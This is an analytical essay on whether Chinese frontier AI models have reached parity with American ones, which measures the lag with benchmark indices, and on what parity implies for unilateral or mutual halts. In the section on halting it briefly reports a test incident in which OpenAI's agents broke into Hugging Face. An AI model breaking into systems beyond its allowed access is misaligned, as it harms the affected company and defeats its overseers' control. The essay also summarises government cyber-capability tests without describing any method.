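# US–China parity in frontier AI models and the possibility of a halt

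## What is claimed about Chinese parity and halting AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google long faced little competition in building them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, which added a new argument to the existing dispute over whether to stop frontier development. Many people held that the United States could no longer stop alone, because China would take the lead. Others argued that the two countries now had more reason to stop together, because either could lose the competition.

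Both sides of the debate over halting AI argue from parity, meaning that the best Chinese and American models are about equally capable. Rough parity allows a lag of a few months between the first American model to reach a given level of capability and the first Chinese model to reach it.

### Halting and pacing

People who want to halt AI mostly worry about losing control of it. Developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that pursues something other than what they wanted. Researchers call this misalignment. A capable enough misaligned system might act against people's wishes in ways that nobody could correct. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named two major risks, humans losing control of AI and one person or company having too much power. It also cites incidents during tests,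 including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A halt stops the development of more capable frontier models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met, but leaves existing models running. Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it, and most of the public argument in 2026 concerns pacing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known advocate of pacing, has said that he does not mean a halt to model training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts as pacing both limits on compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models) and limits on using AI to automate AI research. It does not count a rule requiring longer safety tests before release, since capabilities inside the companies would keep growing just as fast.

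Either country could in principle halt alone, but Americans use "unilateral halt" to mean that the United States stops while China remains free to continue. In a mutual verified halt, both countries agree to stop and each can check that the other is complying. An argument against a unilateral halt may not apply to a mutual one, and speakers who reject "a moratorium" often do not specify which they mean.

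### The release of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working at length before it answers. It is also an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. They started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model that the company had released a month earlier, and set it questions whose answers a program could check. The model made sixteen attempts at each question, the program marked them, and training made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely in future. In an early version trained only in this way, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 compared with o1 as follows (scores in per cent):

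| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot | software engineering | 53.3 | 61.7 |
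| SimpleQA | factual recall | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on problems with checkable answers, where its training had concentrated, but trailed it badly on factual knowledge. DeepSeek tested R1 itself. For o1, it used the scores OpenAI had published, because DeepSeek's researchers found o1 hard to access from mainland China.

The cost claim probably did more than the scores to make R1 famous. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sam Winter-Levy gave the usual version, which is that training took less than $6 million and only about 2,000 chips. That figure belongs to V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek notes that this total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Guo and colleagues put the further training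 for R1 at $294,000. Even with those omissions, the contrast with American models was large. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites Stanford estimates of about $79 million in compute for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. He adds that DeepSeek's efficiency claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them. The price to customers was easier to check. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, against $60 for the preview version of o1.

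Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had already made its Qwen models open when DeepSeek released R1. According to The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025), Chinese models were regularly among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, four starting from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama, on some 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by a precursor of R1. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

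Distillation also lets a follower learn cheaply from a leader. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such material during the last phase of that training. What would happen if the Americans stopped depends heavily on how much of China's progress relies on American models in this way.

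### First reactions

Share prices fell on 27 January, a week after the release. Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China's DeepSeek* (2025) put the loss at roughly $1 trillion across the American market. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, accounted for $589 billion of that, the largest one-day loss of market value by any company until then. Taboga's comparison with a later release fits the view that investors feared lower demand for chips more than they feared Chinese capability as such. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which was also near the frontier but was not claimed to be comparably cheap. The S&P 500 index fell by 1.5%, as it had in January 2025, but Nvidia lost 4.6% instead of 17%, and rival Chinese developers had the heaviest losses. Taboga stresses that other news moved prices in both weeks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

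A week into his second term, Donald Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused" on winning. He also called a cheaper way of building models "a positive" because American companies might then avoid spending billions (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*). Altman responded that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward, and neither man treated the news as a reason to slow down.

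At the height of the excitement, The Diplomat's article claimed that American startups had lost a supposed lead of two to three years, that US export controls (the rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China) no longer tightly constrained China, and that China "might be in the lead". Comparisons with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States, were widespread that week.

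Many specialists disagreed. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for the London defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts denied that DeepSeek's R1 was a turning point. DeepSeek had obtained its H800 chips before American controls covered them in October 2023, so the controls had barely had time to take effect, and its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge. Western companies already knew many of the techniques and could apply the rest with far more compute. Roberts thought it unlikely that China would surpass the United States in the medium term, as long as more compute kept producing better models.

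Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collected more mixed views at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Michael Horowitz judged American companies still ahead but inferred from DeepSeek's use of existing models that the advantage of moving first "may be limited". Rush Doshi thought it too early to conclude that the export controls had failed, since DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes that the government could close. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, called the breakthrough "not a Sputnik moment, yet".

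The sceptics have a good case that one model, trained on American-designed chips and equal to o1 on some tests, did not establish overall parity. Horowitz's remark is more relevant to a halt, because it implies that even a real American lead might not last long once the leader stopped.

### Two claims and a third

The first claim is that parity makes a unilateral halt unacceptable, because if the United States stopped while China was level or nearly level, China would take the lead within months and gain whatever military and economic power the best AI confers. ChinaTalk describes the common intuition as China continuing at roughly its old rate until it takes the lead. Politicians put it more bluntly. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI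 ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. Kumari quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The argument depends on several premises about what a lead is worth and what China would do, and each could be false even if the others are true.

The second claim is that parity makes a mutual halt easier to negotiate. A country far ahead would give up a probable victory by agreeing to stop, and a country far behind has little to offer in return. When the two are level, neither can count on winning, each has something to trade, and both face the same danger from systems they cannot control. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have argued along these lines. The claim is about incentives, so it can be true even if no agreement follows, since the two governments might distrust each other too much or have no way to check compliance. The Atlantic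 Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ahead of a meeting between the two presidents, took roughly this attitude to a joint slowdown. Its full title says not to count on the two men but not to count them out either.

A third position, held by Amodei, is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead. Qian quotes and then questions this claim in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If China's speed does not depend on America's, a six-month lead, about what ChinaTalk currently estimates, would let the United States stop for six months before it began to fall behind. At parity it could not stop at all without falling behind. On this account, a lead allows for pacing or a short pause, but no finite lead is enough for a halt without an end date. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before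 they felt able to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can already pace, because the advantage that matters is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months' lead in research.

The second and third positions recommend opposite policies. Someone who wants a larger lead will ask for tighter export controls and measures against distillation. If the second claim is right, these policies weaken the bargain by taking away part of what China has to trade. They also affect how Chinese observers interpret American talk of restraint. The experts Qi quotes saw both the calls for a slowdown and the refusals of one as ways to contain China.

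### Infeasible or unacceptable?

People on all sides tend to confuse the claim that a halt is infeasible, meaning it cannot be done whatever anyone decides, with the claim that it is unacceptable, meaning those in charge could do it but will not choose to. A mutual halt might turn out to be infeasible, for instance if no inspection could detect a secret training run.

Chinese parity would not prevent a halt in the United States, because the American government could still forbid large training runs on its own territory. Johnson's remark implies that a moratorium is possible but would mean giving up the lead. Qian reaches a similar view from the Chinese side of the subject, calling "but China" a psychological problem more than one of capability. On this view, perceived threats influence how far ahead the United States thinks it needs to be more than benchmarks do.

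One objection is that an American halt cannot stop frontier development everywhere while China continues, so a halt with that aim looks infeasible. This is correct, but it does not depend on parity. Even if China were two years behind, it would eventually reach today's frontier, so a unilateral halt could only delay development. Parity shortens that delay and makes halting a greater sacrifice for the United States.

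Whether a halt is infeasible or unacceptable affects what would count as evidence. An accident, an election or a credible offer from Beijing can make an unacceptable halt acceptable even if the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't change, whereas an infeasible halt stays infeasible until technology or institutions change. Showing that parity has ruled out an American halt therefore requires evidence about the beliefs and preferences of the people who would decide.

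### Three tests for a marker

Much of the debate treats parity as a marker, meaning an observable event or condition that is said to show a halt is no longer achievable. To serve as a marker, parity should pass three tests.

1. It can be observed. People outside the companies can tell whether it has happened, and roughly when.
2. It changes what actors will accept. Some government or company that would have agreed to a halt beforehand refuses afterwards.
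3. It does not reverse.

The date of US–China parity depends on the measure. Results in competition mathematics support dating it to January 2025, when R1 was released, but results in factual recall do not. According to Qian, benchmarks have kept showing China months behind, while people in Washington have continued to describe it as catching up or winning. If officials act on that impression, the measured lag will not predict what they do.

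It is hard to tell from the first reactions whether R1 changed what anyone would accept. To pass the test, parity would have to change the mind of someone who had been willing to halt. In the week before the shares fell, Trump had already signed an executive order meant to secure American dominance in AI, so DeepSeek can hardly have turned him against a halt. Altman did decide to speed up some releases, but his company had not been about to stop.

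Parity might also not last. CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap* concluded from R1 that today's leader may not lead tomorrow, in a competition with no endpoint, and Roberts's argument about chips gives one reason why a closed gap might reopen. If parity is the test of whether a halt is possible, the answer could therefore change from one year to the next. The publication of R1's weights, by contrast, is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, but R1 already exists, and a halt would apply to models that nobody has built yet.

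## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

On broad tests, the best Chinese models of late 2026 are about six or seven months behind the best American ones. Published figures vary much more widely. Those available in October and November 2026 included gaps of 3% and 18 points, a lag of two to three months, and a warning of a lag of up to nine months. The figures differ mostly because people compared different models, used different tests, and converted scores into months or percentages in different ways.

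### How to compute a lag

Measuring the lag requires scores for Chinese and American models on the same scale. The lag is the number of months from the date an American model first reached a Chinese model's score to the Chinese model's release.

Comparisons often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimates how difficult each of many benchmarks is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the model scores that best predict all the observed results. Epoch can therefore score a model that hasn't been tested on every benchmark. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

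Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind American models when it was released on 16 July 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. It scores 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scores slightly lower, at 156.2. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6, which was released on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3.

Counting instead from GPT-5.3 Codex, the last American record that K3 beat, gives a gap of 5.3 months. Companies release models in jumps, so the American frontier was never at exactly 157.3, and the true gap lies between the two counts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports both, one as an underestimate and the other as an overestimate.

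DeepSeek-R1's lag depends heavily on which American model we count from. R1 scores 139.7, and OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7. Counting from o1's release gives a lag of 34 days. Counting from the September 2024 release of o1-mini, the last American record-holder that R1 beat, gives 4.3 months. Epoch's published minimum lag is four months, which suggests that Epoch uses something like the second count.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put its lag at about three to seven months if the American scores are exactly right.

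The lag also grows every day that no better Chinese model appears. On 26 January 2026, no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, which was then 9.4 months old. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which beat o3 and fell short only of GPT-5 and its successors, so the lag dropped to 5.7 months. Measuring only on the days when strong Chinese models are released therefore understates the usual lag.

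Epoch AI avoids this by computing the lag for every day and averaging. It found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and ranged from 4 to 14. The lag peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch's most recent comparison put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

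Seven months is a long time at the current pace. One measure of a model's ability is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a person. This length is doubling about every four months, according to scaling01. On that trend, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

### Why a few per cent can mean several months

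Since September 2024, the top American score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, and other ways of fitting the trend give about 15. At these rates, seven months of progress is 8 to 9 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model in the data to mid-August 2026, scores 162.5, so a model seven months behind it would score only about 5% lower.

K3 scored 5.2 points below Fable 5 when it came out. A newspaper could have accurately reported this as either a 3% gap or a lag of more than four months, but many readers would take a 3% gap to mean the models were tied.

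Converting points to months is only rough, because the first American model to pass a given score usually passes it by some margin. R1 scored three points below o1, which at 14 points a year would be a lag of two and a half months, but R1 came out only five weeks after o1.

A percentage is also hard to interpret on a scale with no natural zero. Arena is a website where users choose between two models' answers, and it turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had 1,593 points on Arena's web-development ranking and Claude Fable 5 had 1,654. The difference is 3.7% of the higher rating. Under the usual Elo formula, it means users would prefer Fable 5's work about 59% of the time. If the site added 1,000 points to every rating, the difference would fall to 2.3% of the higher rating, but users would still prefer Fable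 5's work just as often.

The best-known percentage comes from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, which put the American lead at 2.7% as of March 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported this as near parity, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted the Index as saying the gap had "effectively closed". Earlier editions took this comparison from Arena. If the 2026 edition did too, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, meaning that voters preferred the American model in about 56% of votes.

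Votes are good evidence of which model people like, but weaker evidence of which is better at the most demanding work, since most voters cannot tell which of two long proofs is correct. The AI Index also found that the lead had switched between American and Chinese models several times since early 2025, which has not happened on Epoch's index.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, publishes another series that measures the gap in per cent. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then 9% in May and 6% in June. It also mentions two Chinese entries in the ranking of LiveBench, a public benchmark. By October the gap was around 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The fall suggests that Chinese models were catching up on whatever tests went into the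 figure, but a 3% gap is compatible with a lag of several months.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new flagship, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model solves the task with probability

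p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The probability of success is one half when a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, and it approaches one as ability increases. CAISI finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It puts ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

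DeepSeek's own figures had made V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores, in per cent, explain the difference:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96 | 90 |
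| SWE-Bench Verified | repairs to real software | 81 | 74 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |

Both models score close to 100% on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 Pro does much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on the ARC-AGI-2 set, which few outsiders have seen.

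An American agency might have an interest in choosing tests that make a Chinese model look bad, but CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, but Epoch AI's index shows nearly the same gap. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on that index, and GPT-5 was the first model to exceed that score, 8.5 months earlier.

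The index also suggests that the eight-month lag was more DeepSeek's than China's as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, was only five months behind, with a score of 151.0 from Epoch. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, but not necessarily the most capable one that existed.

CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, supports this. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both at most two months old. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thought GLM-5.2 was as good as the American models then on sale, though The Next Web (2026) notes that he had estimated the American lead at six to nine months only weeks before.

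CAISI has not yet found a Chinese model that matches the leading American models. In 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they performed worse than American ones. That November, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model up to then, but still behind the leading American models.

The UK AI Security Institute found a shorter lag in a July result that covers only cyber tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the result in *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026). GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. On a set of 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The lag was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack.

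Kimi K3 did worse in cyber than its general scores would suggest. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

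The two institutes call these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the gap in what the public can use is smaller than the test scores imply.

### Artificial Analysis and the autumn of 2026

Many press reports of near parity rely on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. In mid-2026 the index combined nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on it, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that K3 and GLM-5.3 were tied at 60 points, behind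 Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.

scaling01 computed K3's lag on this index as 1.2 to 1.6 months, about a quarter to a third of its lag on Epoch's. He argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability, since agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. If the trends of July had continued, Chinese models would have overtaken American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, and never on Epoch's.

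The trends did not continue. K3 had not changed, but by September new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth place. In late November Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

Much of the gap's increase from 3 points to 18 in three months must come from Artificial Analysis changing its index during that time, since K3.1 Pro can hardly be 13 points worse than its predecessor. The additions included a test of how often models make things up, on which Chinese models do less well. But the Korea Times attributes K3's fall to ninth to new releases from the companies above it. If those models really were better, the change of method cannot explain the fall.

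The estimate of up to nine months, also from the Tom's Hardware article, is a forecast. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. The forecast is that this gap will grow to as much as nine months if tighter rules on renting chips abroad and American companies' defences against distillation slow Chinese developers down.

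The table shows the main figures. In the rows marked "Epoch scores", the first number is the lag behind the first American model to reach the Chinese model's score, and the second is the lag behind the last American record that the Chinese model beat.

| Date | Chinese model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Epoch scores | 1.1 to 4.3 months |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Epoch scores | 3.3 to 3.8 months |
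| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch scores | 6.7 to 7.2 months |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Epoch scores | 5.7 to 7.6 months |
| March 2026 | best available | Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Epoch scores | 5.0 to 6.4 months |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Epoch scores | 5.2 to 6.0 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | about 6 months |
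| June 2026 | best available | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AI Security Institute, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch scores | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | third place |
| September 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | ninth place |
| October 2026 | best available | Bloomberg Intelligence | 3% |
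| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, new method | 47 against 65 points |
| November 2026 | Chinese models in general | forecast in Tom's Hardware | up to 9 months |

On Epoch's scores, the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1. It widened during 2025, narrowed again until K3, and has probably widened since. The intervals are wide, so I would not read much into any single change, but the scores don't show the gap closing steadily.

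### Unreleased models, narrow training and open weights

All of these comparisons date models by public release. ChinaTalk argues that this understates the American lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason, though that figure is one writer's personal estimate.

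Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. scaling01 estimates its score on Epoch's index at 161. The first model on Epoch's list to reach that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, two months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos.

Counting unreleased models makes little difference to K3's own lag. K3 was well below Mythos, and the first listed American model to beat K3's score came out only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos. Unreleased models matter more for estimating how long China will take to reach the current American level. Extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 expects a Chinese model to match Mythos around March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos, compared with K3's lag of five months on the usual count.

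Benchmarks can also favour a developer that trains for them. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Vision and agent tasks made up 24 of the 35, and none covered cyber, biology, chemistry or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs itself, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

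Benchmarks can distort the gap without anyone cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes companies across the industry buying training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It describes GLM-5.3's scores as genuine but the model as probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol. American companies also buy such data, so the practice distorts the gap only if Chinese developers do it more or gain more from it. CAISI's results on private tests suggest that one or the other was true for at least V4 Pro.

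Several of the figures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found open-weight models four months behind on average, up from its earlier figure of three. This figure and the seven-month average for China don't show that the gap has almost halved, because the seven-month average covers 2023 to 2025 and a different set of models.

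The lag of Chinese models behind American ones could diverge from the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Alibaba sells its largest Qwen 4 model only as an online service, so a comparison of open-weight models would leave it out. If an American company such as Thinking Machines released the best open-weight model, the open-weight lag would shrink without any Chinese progress. Developers may also announce a model before they publish its weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, so the measured lag depends on which date one uses.

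Most benchmarks also don't measure how much a model costs to run or how many copies its owner can run at once. China's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven CAISI benchmarks. The number of copies depends on chips, and the United States has far more of them.

### How Chinese developers judge the gap

Leading Chinese developers have mostly been more cautious than the headlines. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening, even though recent open releases suggested the opposite. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers blamed limited compute and export controls, and that American infrastructure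 is 10 to 100 times larger. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

Developers who want better access to chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are. But Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had together just raised more than $1 billion in Hong Kong, so Tang also had a reason not to tell new shareholders that the gap may be widening. His worry fits Epoch's scores for 2025. It didn't hold in the first half of 2026, partly because of his own company's models, but the autumn looks more like what he feared.

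Academics and officials gave China Daily a more optimistic account in October 2026. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch's data support neither estimate. The largest lag Epoch found from 2023 onwards was 14 months, well before R1, and its index put K3 more than four months behind on the day K3 was released.

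Yu Xiaohui, formerly president of a Chinese government research academy for telecommunications, seems to me to have described the gap more accurately. He considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. That matches CAISI's results for V4 Pro fairly closely, though CAISI did not test performance in Chinese. In the same article, Tang, also a professor at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental architecture.

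### Has "parity" ever been accurate?

Chinese models have matched or beaten American ones at some kinds of work. R1 equalled o1 in competition mathematics. GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026. K3 led all models on Arena's web-development ranking in July 2026 and matched Fable 5 at optimising code for AI chips, a skill that speeds up AI research.

Chinese models have not reached parity with American ones in general capability. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, as was every later record-holder in its data to August 2026. American models also lead in CAISI's broad evaluations. The case for parity relies on user votes, rankings that weight coding and agent work heavily, and percentages that obscure a gap of several months' progress.

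"Rough parity" is easier to defend. It describes January 2025 and July 2026 reasonably well, but it fits November 2025 badly and is a stretch for November 2026, with a gap of six to seven months. But by the first of the two counts, the lag on Epoch's scores stayed below ten months from R1's release to August 2026. A year-long American halt would exceed that lag, so whether China would keep advancing during the halt matters more than whether the gap is four months or seven.

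## Why would parity make an American halt unacceptable?

If China kept up its usual speed through a one-year American halt, a Chinese lag of seven months would turn into a Chinese lead of five. People who say the United States could not accept that usually rely on four premises:

1. China is level with the United States in frontier AI, or nearly so.
2. China would continue while the United States stopped.
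3. Whoever leads gains a decisive or lasting advantage.
4. A Chinese advantage of that kind would be worse than the danger of continuing.

The case against the United States halting alone depends on all four premises. Parity only affects how soon China would take the lead. A Chinese lead does harm only if it brings power over other countries, and Americans would still have to weigh that harm against the danger they would avoid by halting. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone could accept the first three premises and still favour a halt.

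In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The belief behind his remark is older than DeepSeek-R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's chip restrictions partly to the idea that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, would gain irreversible dominance.

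### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in detail in 2024, in a chapter of *Situational Awareness* called "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects AI systems to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human scientists. Billions of automated researchers would then work on weapons and make decades of military progress within a few years.

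Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner believes a lead in superintelligence could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find submarines that are undetectable today.

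Aschenbrenner also thinks the leader will need time for safety. The United States might have to delay for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control what it was building. With a lead of two years it could use some of that time for this, but with a lead of two months it would have no margin and would almost certainly race on. So he considers a close race dangerous even if the United States wins it. He dismisses a treaty as fanciful because breakout (a rapid return to forbidden development) would be too easy and too tempting.

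Dario Amodei made a similar argument to ChinaTalk in February 2025, shortly after R1 came out. If the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", he said, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing ahead, because the technology has so much economic and military value. He said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety, but that an evenly matched country would have "no options", because it would have to fear both that its rival's systems were unsafe and that the rival would use them to dominate it.

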